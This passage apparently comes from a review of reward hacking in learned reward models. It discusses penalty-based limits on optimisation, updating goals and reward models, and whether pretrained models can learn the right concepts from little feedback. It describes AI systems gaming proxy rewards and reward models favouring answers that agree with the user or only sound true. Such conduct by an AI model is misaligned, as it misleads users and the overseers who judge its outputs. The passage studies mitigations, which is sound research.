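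**Limiting optimisation.** *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that penalising a system for departing from its original behaviour can ensure that true reward improves, provided the learned reward is correlated with the true one under the original behaviour. Training with this kind of penalty gave higher true reward in all the environments tested. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the strength of the penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. A learned reward with a correlation of 0.5 therefore needs about twice the penalty of one with 0.9. However, developers rarely know r, because measuring it requires knowing the true reward. A strong penalty also prevents some of the improvements that optimisation could bring.

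Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete goal can work if the person keeps updating it. The goal should always include the attributes that bring the most benefit for the resources they use. On the website, these are revenue and engagement until all four values reach 5. After that, diversity and well-being would bring more benefit, so the designers should change the goal or stop. This works only if the machine wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for people to react.

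A learned reward can be updated by collecting new comparisons of the answers that optimisation produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has people compare the behaviour of the optimised system with that of a trusted reference system, and proves limits on total regret under certain assumptions. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

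### Whether pretrained models already know enough

If a language model has already learned concepts such as honesty and kindness from ordinary text, feedback only has to pick out the right ones. This would meet the requirement of 4 million bits calculated by Marklund and colleagues, because those bits could come from any source. Four million bits is half a megabyte, a tiny fraction of the size of a modern language model, although the researchers believe that realistic tasks would need vastly more.

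Picking out a concept could take little data. By the counting formula for learning rules, 168 consistent comparisons are enough to choose among a million candidate concepts with at most 10% error. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, five comparisons were enough to adapt a reward model to a new quality such as humour, which is consistent with this, although random directions produced much of the gain. The proof by Shang and colleagues also offers some support. If a pretrained model rarely gives terrible answers, a reward model's errors about such answers may do little harm during short training.

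The strongest evidence against the argument is that models don't always use the concepts they have. The reward models in *One Bias After Another* favoured the correct answer until a user suggested a wrong one. So they had the relevant knowledge, but they also gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user. Likewise, the length penalty made a pretrained language model less accurate, even though its reward model was also pretrained.

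The feedback may also fail to distinguish the right concept from a similar one. A pretrained model probably has separate concepts of an answer that is true and an answer that sounds true to the person judging it. If the two concepts lead to different choices in only 1% of comparisons, the formula's allowance for error has to fall from 10% to below 1%. This raises the number of comparisons from 168 to about 1,700, and inconsistent judgements would raise it further. If the concepts always lead to the same choice in the data, no number of comparisons will distinguish them. They are most likely to differ when the judges can't tell that an answer is wrong, and in those cases the feedback favours the answer that sounds true.
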